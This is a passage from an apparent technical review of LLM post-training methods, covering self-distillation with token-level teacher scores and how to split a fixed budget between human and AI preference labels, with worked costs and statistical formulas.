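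Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated responses. The model was apparently trained on the same problems it was tested on, using a random half of the test cases. SDPO and GRPO can still be compared fairly, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.5% without such training, so comparing it with either is much less meaningful.

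They also tested whether the improvement came from denser feedback or from more informative feedback. In one version they averaged the token scores into a single number for the whole response, which removes the density but keeps the information from the error messages. This version beat GRPO, and scoring tokens separately did better still. Both factors therefore contributed, so density explains only part of SDPO's gain over pass/fail training.

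The kind of information made a large difference too.

| What the teacher's prompt included | Student's accuracy after 60 steps |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own correct solutions | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 44.5% |

Error messages alone gave no advantage over GRPO's final score. Adding the original attempt made things worse because it biased the teacher towards repeating that attempt.

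On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was pass or fail, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% across two models. About nine tenths of this lead comes from chemistry, where one model scored 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. The average lead across the other subjects and tool use is about 0.4 points. SDPO's responses were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, and they tended to repeat words like "Wait" and "Hmm" less.

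The model has to be good enough to make sense of the feedback. SDPO barely beat GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), which puts the reference answer in the teacher's prompt, also found that the method needs a moderately capable model. It reports nearly eight times the token efficiency of GRPO on competition mathematics. *Self-Distillation Zero* uses even less information, telling the model only whether its response was right. The model then revises the response, and the revising version scores the tokens of the original. The paper reports gains of at least 10% over the starting models.

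Teaching a model with its own solutions can make its responses less diverse. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* found that first-attempt accuracy was strong, but further attempts improved accuracy less than they should have because the responses had become too similar. This tradeoff is bad for a developer who can check many attempts and keep the best.

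### Comments from a larger model

Error messages exist only for tasks that a program can check. For other tasks, an AI judge can write comments, and Song and colleagues tested two ways of learning from them. The student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered a question, Qwen3-235B commented on the answer, and the student tried again. In self-distillation, the student learns to produce the revised answer without being given the comment. In feedback modelling, it also learns to predict the judge's comment.

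Neither method scores the tokens of the original answer. Every token of the revised answer gets the same weight, equal to that answer's reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Feedback modelling provides a training target for every token of the comment, but the student must still connect the comment to the right part of the answer.

The table shows performance on the first attempt, with no comments available.

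| Test | GRPO | GRPO with comments and a second attempt | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Stories (LitBench, out of 10) | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Mixed writing (WritingBench, out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

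Simply adding comments to reinforcement learning made little difference to first attempts, because the student learned to use comments but not to do well without them. The two new methods more than doubled scores on these puzzles but raised mathematics scores by only 2 to 4 points.

Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the comments mattered by replacing each one with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation was then much less effective on both logic puzzles and mathematics. The useful content may have included information the student lacked, since the judge is about 30 times larger. Sharma and colleagues' question about AI preferences also applies here, and a fair test would compare these methods with training the student on the judge's own answers.

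### A stronger teacher can be useless

Li and colleagues also found that some good teachers have no effect. They distilled two teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. One was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained on the same kind of data. The other was a model of the student's size that had been through further reinforcement learning. The larger teacher was slightly better at mathematics, but the student learned nothing from it. The student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and the smaller teacher when it learned from that one.

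Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must know something the student's training didn't already cover, and must reason in a similar enough style for the student to follow. They measure style by how far the two models' most likely next tokens overlap. This overlap rose from about 72% to 91% in the successful runs and stayed flat in the failed one. The teacher in the failed run gave right answers higher average scores than wrong ones about as reliably as the successful teacher did, but the student couldn't use those scores to improve its responses. The researchers suspect that the scores pushed the student in conflicting directions and partly cancelled, though they haven't tested this.

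A developer can't check either condition by looking up benchmark scores, but can at least fix a difference in style. When Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on 200,000 of the teacher's responses, a teacher that had been disappointing became effective. Even using the prompt wording from the teacher's own training helped.

Long responses cause further trouble because the more text the student writes, the less it resembles what the teacher would have produced. Li and colleagues cut off student responses at different points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's continuations were right 37 percentage points more often than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. In training, responses of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens gave the best results. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000 tokens, training became unstable late on, and in the 15,000-token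 run the instability started at the ends of the responses and spread towards the beginning. Agents that work for hours produce far longer sequences.

### Most of the scores may be unnecessary

Discarding some of the teacher's token scores doesn't always hurt the student, which suggests that not every score teaches it something new. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) discarded scores at random while training a 0.6-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The student reached 38.4% accuracy with 80% of the tokens and 30.2% with all of them. The paper suggests that a small student can't use that much supervision from a larger teacher. But random selection can't favour the informative tokens, so the benefit must come from some effect on the training process, and training on all the tokens with different settings might have done as well. In another experiment, with a student and teacher of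 equal size, a random 10% of tokens did almost as well as all of them.

Careful selection can make the share of tokens needed much smaller. In *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026), training on between 0.1% and 1% of the tokens matched or exceeded full distillation in some mathematical and medical tests. The method selected tokens partly by how reliably a single sampled token could estimate the right update.

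*Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for this redundancy. Scores at two positions in a response can push the model's parameters in nearly the same direction even when the positions count as different states, while other scores reflect quirks of one response that won't recur. The $O(N)$ argument for distillation treats the number of scored tokens as the amount of information, and this is another reason not to. Scoring fewer tokens wouldn't necessarily save developers much, since the teacher processes the whole response in one pass anyway.

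### Large scores in the wrong places

*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examined how a self-teacher's scores are distributed across the code a model writes. The token on which student and teacher disagreed most was part of a comment, a docstring (a programmer's description of a function) or similar text irrelevant to the program's logic in 45% to 71% of cases. It was the primary cause of the program's failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases.

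Such tokens can still affect what comes next. A comment such as "sort the list first" has no effect when the program runs, but a model that has just written it will probably go on to sort the list. When the teacher took over at the position of such a token and finished the program, the solution was correct in 13.3% of cases. When the researchers changed only that token and let the student finish, the rate was 9.9%. These rates would be more informative alongside the student's success rate when it tries again from the same position, since some second attempts succeed by luck.

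According to the paper, SDPO's advantage over GRPO may come less from correcting specific errors than from nudging the student onto a better path. If so, token scores can improve training without being good explanations of what went wrong, and a developer can't rely on the largest score to find out why a program failed.

### Blame that doesn't reach earlier tokens

Most versions of the method compare student and teacher one position at a time and ignore how an early token affects later disagreement. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, use a two-step problem to prove that this can lead to a worse policy. The model's first choice determines which branch it enters, and the model disagrees with its teacher in only one branch. Token-by-token training ignores how the model reached that branch, so it doesn't correct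 the first choice. The model's policy stays the same and gets an average reward of 1/3. If the later disagreement also counts against the first choice, the model learns to choose differently and gets 2/5.

Their own method, DistIL, passes disagreement back in this way. On materials science questions, it did better than a version with the same loss that corrected each token only for its own disagreement. But Thinking Machines tried passing later scores back to earlier tokens and saw no improvement. The proof shows that the problem can occur, but these two results leave it unclear how often it matters in practice.

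The local version may even be preferable. It is structured much like MONA, the training method that prevents multi-step cheating, but uses the teacher's probability in place of the overseer's approval. If later agreement counts towards earlier tokens, a model can also earn reward by steering towards text where agreement with its teacher is easy. Nobody seems to have tested whether this causes real problems.

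### Moving towards a better teacher can lower the reward

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that a small step towards a better teacher can make the student worse. The table below illustrates their argument with invented numbers for three possible answers. The last two columns show the student's probabilities after one small step under idealised forms of the usual distillation objective and DistIL's, respectively.

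| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Usual objective | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.597 | 0.595 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.332 | 0.300 |
| Average reward | | 0.375 | 0.650 | 0.369 | 0.403 |

The teacher is far better than the student on average, but both give the bad answer the same probability. The usual objective moves probability from the mediocre answer, which the student overuses, to the other answers, partly according to how likely the student already is to give them. The bad answer is six times as likely as the excellent one, so it gains more. DistIL moves each probability directly towards the teacher's, and the reward goes up.

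With a fixed teacher, the drop is temporary. If training continues, the student's probabilities eventually match the teacher's and its reward reaches 0.65. The drop is more serious when training stops early or when the teacher keeps changing, as it does in SDPO.

DistIL's advantage over SDPO in experiments was fairly small. It scored 48.2% on the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 46.7% for SDPO, and led by about 3 points on average across four sciences. The average is a better basis for comparison than any single subject, because scores in one subject can change a lot between runs. When Agrawal and colleagues reran SDPO with its original settings, Qwen3-8B scored 63.6% in biology, against 56.8% in the original paper, but the average over the four sciences changed by only 0.1 points.

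One experiment used 738 mathematics problems chosen because models almost never solve them. GRPO learned nothing from these because every attempt failed and so received the same reward. With reference solutions in the teacher's prompt, DistIL raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME'25 from 50.3% to 55.3%. Fine-tuning directly on the reference solutions lowered it to 43.1%. SDPO, with the same solutions, scored 49.6%, roughly level with the starting model, so dense scores did not always lead to improvement.

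### Evidence beyond mathematics and code

There is much less evidence for goals such as following instructions, being honest or refusing harmful requests. The most relevant experiment is Thinking Machines' attempt to build an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher on general chat prompts. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%.

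This is a practical use of the method, because developers often fine-tune a finished assistant and find that it has lost some of its earlier training. They already have the original model to use as a teacher, and its style is likely to suit the student. However, IF-eval, the test used here, checks things like format and length. It does not measure whether more important behaviour, such as declining to help with a crime, would recover equally well.

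Results are mixed on whether self-distillation preserves such behaviour. After training on programming, Hübotter and colleagues' model scored 83.2 on IFEval, down from 83.9, and its Arena-Hard score for creative writing fell from 13.7 to 11.1. GRPO lowered both scores slightly more. But *Denser ≠ Better* found that when models learned several tasks one after another, SDPO caused more forgetting than GRPO and sometimes made the model collapse, partly because formatting quirks passed back and forth between student and teacher, growing each time. One round of training may be too short for this loop to do much damage.

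Song and colleagues' writing scores come closest to measuring quality that no program can check, though AI judges gave the scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues got modest gains from real users' replies. Researchers have also started to study refusals. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), an AI judge counted only explicit refusals, not vague or evasive answers.

On-policy distillation can't be used to decide what good behaviour is, because the teacher must already behave well. People's judgements can enter through the teacher's training or through comments in its prompt, and any bias in those judgements will affect the token scores. A useful experiment would train two copies of a smaller model, one by distillation from a teacher trained on human feedback and the other directly on the same feedback. People could then compare the two copies for honesty and harmlessness as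 well as helpfulness.

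## How should a fixed feedback budget be divided?

The best split depends on the project, but the evidence supports some rough rules. Human labels are most valuable for testing a model and for judging comparisons that an AI judge is likely to get wrong. Problems with checkable answers seem to help more when used to train a strong teacher than when used to train a small model directly. Detailed human feedback is better value for long responses than for short ones.

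### What $1,000 buys

The prices for human feedback below assume pay of $16.50 an hour. The times for long answers come from CH-Wang and colleagues, and those for short summaries come from Scheurer and colleagues.

| Judgement | Time | Price | Number for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person compares two long answers | 419 seconds | $1.92 | 520 |
| Person compares and marks two long answers | 455 seconds | $2.09 | 479 |
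| Person compares two short summaries | 61.5 seconds | $0.28 | 3,550 |
| Person comments on a short summary | 182.5 seconds | $0.84 | 1,200 |
| AI judge compares two answers in both orders | | $0.01 | 100,000 |

Marking long answers costs only 9% more than comparing them, but writing comments on short summaries costs three times as much as comparing them. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) found a bigger difference when 21 people judged responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each judgement took about 57 seconds, and explaining it aloud afterwards took roughly another five minutes. These studies asked for different kinds of detail, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable.

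How much cheaper AI labels are also depends on the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling a short TikTok comment for hate speech cost 8.3 cents with people and about 0.1 cents with GPT-5.2, so human labels cost roughly 80 times as much. For the long answers in the table, they cost 192 times as much.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new model's answers to the old model's, and the true rate is near 50%. An estimate from 100 independent, unbiased human labels has a standard error of 5 points and costs $192. If an AI judge is biased by 5 points, buying more of its labels won't reduce the error below 5 points.

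Adding more AI judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. Statisticians estimate the number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ judges as $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, 32 judges count as about 1.9 independent ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also warns that correlated errors can leave a large panel with few independent votes.

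A small human sample can correct a large AI one, though. In prediction-powered inference, the AI judge labels all $N$ pairs and people label a random $n$ of them as well. The estimated win rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j - G_j)$$

where $G$ is 1 if the AI judge prefers the new model and 0 if not, and $H$ is the same for a person. Say the AI judge prefers the new model in 58% of 10,000 pairs. In the 400 pairs that people also judge, the AI judge prefers it 57% of the time and people 51%. The judge is 6 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 52%.

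This removes the bias but adds the noise of the human sample. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out when the trade is worthwhile. If $D$ is the share of pairs on which the AI judge and a person disagree, and $c_g$ and $c_h$ are the prices of an AI label and a human one, the AI labels help only if

$$D < \frac{c_h}{c_h + c_g}\,\mathrm{Var}(H)$$

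The variance of $H$ is 0.25 when the win rate is 50%. If a human label costs $1.92 and an AI label costs one cent, AI labels help in this calculation only if $D$ is below 24.9%, which means the AI judge must agree with people at least about 75% of the time. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences between chatbots 68.34% of the time.

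If the judge is good enough, the best share of pairs for people to label is

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{D}{\mathrm{Var}(H) - D}}$$

If the AI judge and people agree on 90% of pairs, people should label 5.9% of the pairs, so $1,000 buys about 8,100 AI labels and 480 human ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) also describes a tuned version of the method, which adjusts how much the AI labels count. The table shows the standard error for a $1,000 budget, assuming that both people and the AI judge prefer each model half the time.

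| Agreement between AI judge and people | Human labels only | Simple correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 2.2 points | No help | 2.1 points |
| 75% | 2.2 points | No help | 2.0 points |
| 80% | 2.2 points | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 90% | 2.2 points | 1.5 points | 1.4 points |

For many comparisons, a judge can't reach 90% agreement with human labels because people disagree with each other too often. If each crowdworker picks the better response 74% of the time, as Dubois and colleagues' results suggest, even a perfect judge would agree with any one worker only 74% of the time. The tuned correction could then replace at most 23% of the human labels. The method saves more labels on questions where people nearly always agree, such as whether an answer gives the right date.

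People can also concentrate on the pairs where the AI judge is least reliable. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the chance of asking a person should be proportional to the square root of the expected disagreement between the person and the judge, up to a maximum of 100%. If half the pairs are easy, with 4% disagreement, and half are hard, with 36%, people should see 6% of the easy pairs and 19% of the hard ones, which lowers the standard error from 2.0 points to 1.8. Each human correction must be weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, or the hard pairs would dominate the estimate. The developer also has to guess which pairs are hard before having many human labels, which the researchers acknowledge as a practical problem.

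### Which comparisons should people label?

Training a reward model takes many more labels than measuring a win rate, because the model has to learn thousands of preferences and a win rate is a single number. If the budget is small, most of the training labels will have to come from an AI judge.

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), from the research institute Ai2, describes a method for choosing which comparisons to send to people. The researchers built MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 comparisons labelled by both people and GPT-4. They trained reward models on different mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels and scored each model on RewardBench. They then fitted a quadratic formula that predicts the score from the number of human-labelled comparisons of each kind, such as those with long prompts or two similar responses. With this formula, they could pick the new mixture with the best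 predicted score without training a reward model on each one.

On MultiPref, a mix of AI labels and about 37% human labels beat human labels alone. At the prices above, this mix would cut the cost of labelling 10,000 comparisons from $19,200 to about $7,200. Mixes also beat all-human labels on other datasets, including HelpSteer2 and AlpacaFarm. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, and that the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for a model.

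The gains were measured on RewardBench, whose scores the formula was trained to predict, so the mixtures may be partly tailored to that benchmark. Fitting the formula also required human labels for every comparison in MultiPref, so a developer with $1,000 would have to rely on Ai2's findings about which prompts benefit from human labels. Those findings may not hold for newer AI judges.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find an AI judge's labelling mistakes. The judge labels every pair of responses, and the reward model trains on those labels. The method keeps labels that fit the general pattern, meaning the reward model scores the chosen response far above the rejected one. It reverses labels that the scores strongly contradict, and people check the pairs in between, where the scores are close or mildly contradict the label. The reward model then trains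 on the corrected data, and the process repeats. The researchers report matching the quality of full human labelling on two datasets, one of summaries and one of assistant dialogue, with 6% to 7% of the human effort.

This method should work well for occasional mistakes but not for consistent ones. If the AI judge always prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the judge's biased labels will look reliable. The only safeguard is a human check of less than 0.1% of the data, taken from the pairs that look safest. Reversing labels automatically could also erase real exceptions, such as a correct preference for a short answer.

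Two other recent methods base the human share on how reliable the AI's labels are. In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) send each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert, depending on how uncertain the label is. They report a 78.51% saving on standard benchmarks, with a statistical limit on the error rate. *ACT as Human* (2025) starts from the AI annotator's error rate, so if the AI is right 80% of the time, people review about 20% of the items. It recommends reviewing some extra items, because the model that flags likely mistakes misses some. Both methods suit tasks with a correct label better than comparisons on which reasonable people differ.

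Human labels can also guide the AI judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) retrieved human-labelled pairs similar to each new pair and put them in the judge's prompt as examples. One human label can then influence many AI labels, so a mistake in it can spread to them.

### AI critics find more errors and invent some

People often miss errors in the responses they judge. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested whether AI critiques could help. The team trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to comment on short pieces of Python code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug, which made it easier to tell whether a critique had found it. The contractors then ranked critiques of the code, and the team used the rankings to train CriticGPT with ordinary RLHF.

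CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each example. At $16.50 an hour, a review of that length would cost about $13.75, and experienced programmers usually charge more. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

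CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false alarms. When contractors started from a CriticGPT critique, they often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT's but contained fewer nonexistent problems, so the contractors mainly helped by removing false alarms.

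McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the response with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" responses without a critique, only 6% got similarly low ratings. If each review cost $2, finding one overrated response would cost about $8 with the critic and $33 without it, excluding the cost of running the critic.

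That comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because reviewers who saw a critique may have accepted it even if the problem was minor or invented. The experiment also didn't test the labels in training, because training models with and without critiques would have been expensive. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels could make training less effective. The detection rates are out of date because today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, but the concern about bias still applies.

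### Answer checks for the teacher, token scores for the student

Even when a program can check answers in place of a judge, good problems with reliable answers can be scarce. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sparse-to-dense rule for deciding which model should train on them. The strongest available model should train on the answer checks, because it is more likely to find good solutions by trial and error. A smaller model should then learn those solutions from the larger model's token-by-token teaching.

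The teacher first trains with GRPO on the checked problems. The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token of the teacher's responses, before moving on to on-policy distillation. The student can finish with GRPO on any leftover checked problems.

The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B as the student, Qwen3-8B as the teacher and a public set of about 17,000 mathematics problems.

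| Training | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checks on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Untrained teacher, then both kinds of teaching | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Teacher with answer checks, then imitation only | 76.0% | 22.4% |
| Teacher with answer checks, then distillation only | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| Teacher with answer checks, then both | 79.3% | 25.2% |

"Untrained" here means the standard Qwen3-8B without the extra reinforcement learning. The student did worse with this teacher than with no teacher, so a larger model isn't enough. Dense scores alone aren't enough either, since a student taught by another 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on answer checks reached 76.5% on MATH, barely better than training it directly. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from what the larger model learned during its own training. With a 14-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored 78.6% on MATH,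 no better than with the 8-billion one.

The three methods ranked in the same order in two smaller replications. With Llama models, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 59.8% on MATH after training on answer checks, 55.4% with an untrained 70-billion-parameter teacher and 62.1% with a trained one. On HumanEval, a programming test, a Qwen2.5 student scored 87.9% after training on answer checks, 87.5% with an untrained teacher and 91.2% with a trained one.

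Sang and colleagues also tried saving half the problems for the student's final round of GRPO. This raised the student's MATH score from 75.4% to 78.5%, whereas repeating the first half of the problems raised it only to 75.7%. Giving all the problems to the teacher did slightly better, at 79.3%, but the gap is small enough that a developer could reasonably choose either.

The teacher-first approach needed about four times the compute of training the student directly (roughly 200 GPU hours instead of 50), plus 1.5 million teacher responses. At an assumed $3 per GPU hour, the extra 150 hours would cost $450. Giving the student four times the compute without a teacher raised its score only to 76.1%, so the extra compute doesn't explain the gain. A developer with many checked problems but little compute might still do better by training the student directly.

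The reported margins of error are probably too small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and a standard error of 1.6 points would require nearly all of them to be about equally hard for the model. The margins also leave out variation between training runs. The teacher scored only 47.7% on AIME 2024, while the Qwen team reported 74.4% for a distilled model of the same size, so these experiments may not show what happens when models perform near their limit. Sang and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, with students of up to 8 billion parameters. The teacher and student must also use the same tokenizer.

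They also make no claim about the best way to combine answer checks with token scores in a single stage. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a way to do this, which keeps the part of the checker's verdict that the teacher's token scores can express and spreads it over the possible next tokens. It reports that this works better than adding the verdict as a separate reward. Like Li and colleagues, *Residual Advantage* (2026) cautions that a strong solver isn't always a good teacher.

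### Splitting $1,000

Suppose a developer has $1,000 to improve a model's long answers to questions about documents, with no answer key and no better model to copy. Here is one reasonable way to spend the money.

| Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|
| 300 pairs that people compare and mark | $626 |
| Second opinions on 40 of those pairs | $77 |
| 10,000 AI comparisons | $100 |
| 100 human comparisons for the final test | $192 |
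| Total | $995 |

The marked pairs come first because each one includes an ordinary comparison. The developer can run the AI judge on the same 300 pairs for $3 and measure its agreement with people to within about 5 points. If the judge agrees with people much less often than people agree with each other, the other $97 would be better spent on about 46 more marked pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues got their improvement from marks on 277 responses, and 300 pairs would provide marks on 600.

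The final test can detect only a large improvement, since 100 comparisons measure a win rate to within about 10 points either way. Small projects often can't afford to check whether a smaller improvement is real. Halving the 10-point margin would take 400 comparisons and cost $768, which would leave very little for training.

With short summaries, the same $192 would buy about 680 test comparisons and narrow the margin to 4 points. Written comments would be harder to justify because each costs as much as three comparisons.

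The plan would change more if a better teacher were available. The $626 for marked pairs would buy about 95,000 answers for the student to imitate, at the earlier estimate of 0.66 cents each. The developer could then keep most of the human budget for testing, which offers the best chance of catching faults the student copied from the teacher. If a program could check the answers, the money would be better spent on good problems and on compute to train the teacher.

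The second opinions, 40 in all, give only a rough estimate of how often people agree, but they could prevent an expensive mistake. People often disagree because their viewpoints differ, not because someone made an error, according to a talk abstract from ICML, a machine learning conference. If agreement is low, the developer should therefore buy fewer labels from each person and hire more people, chosen to resemble the model's eventual users.
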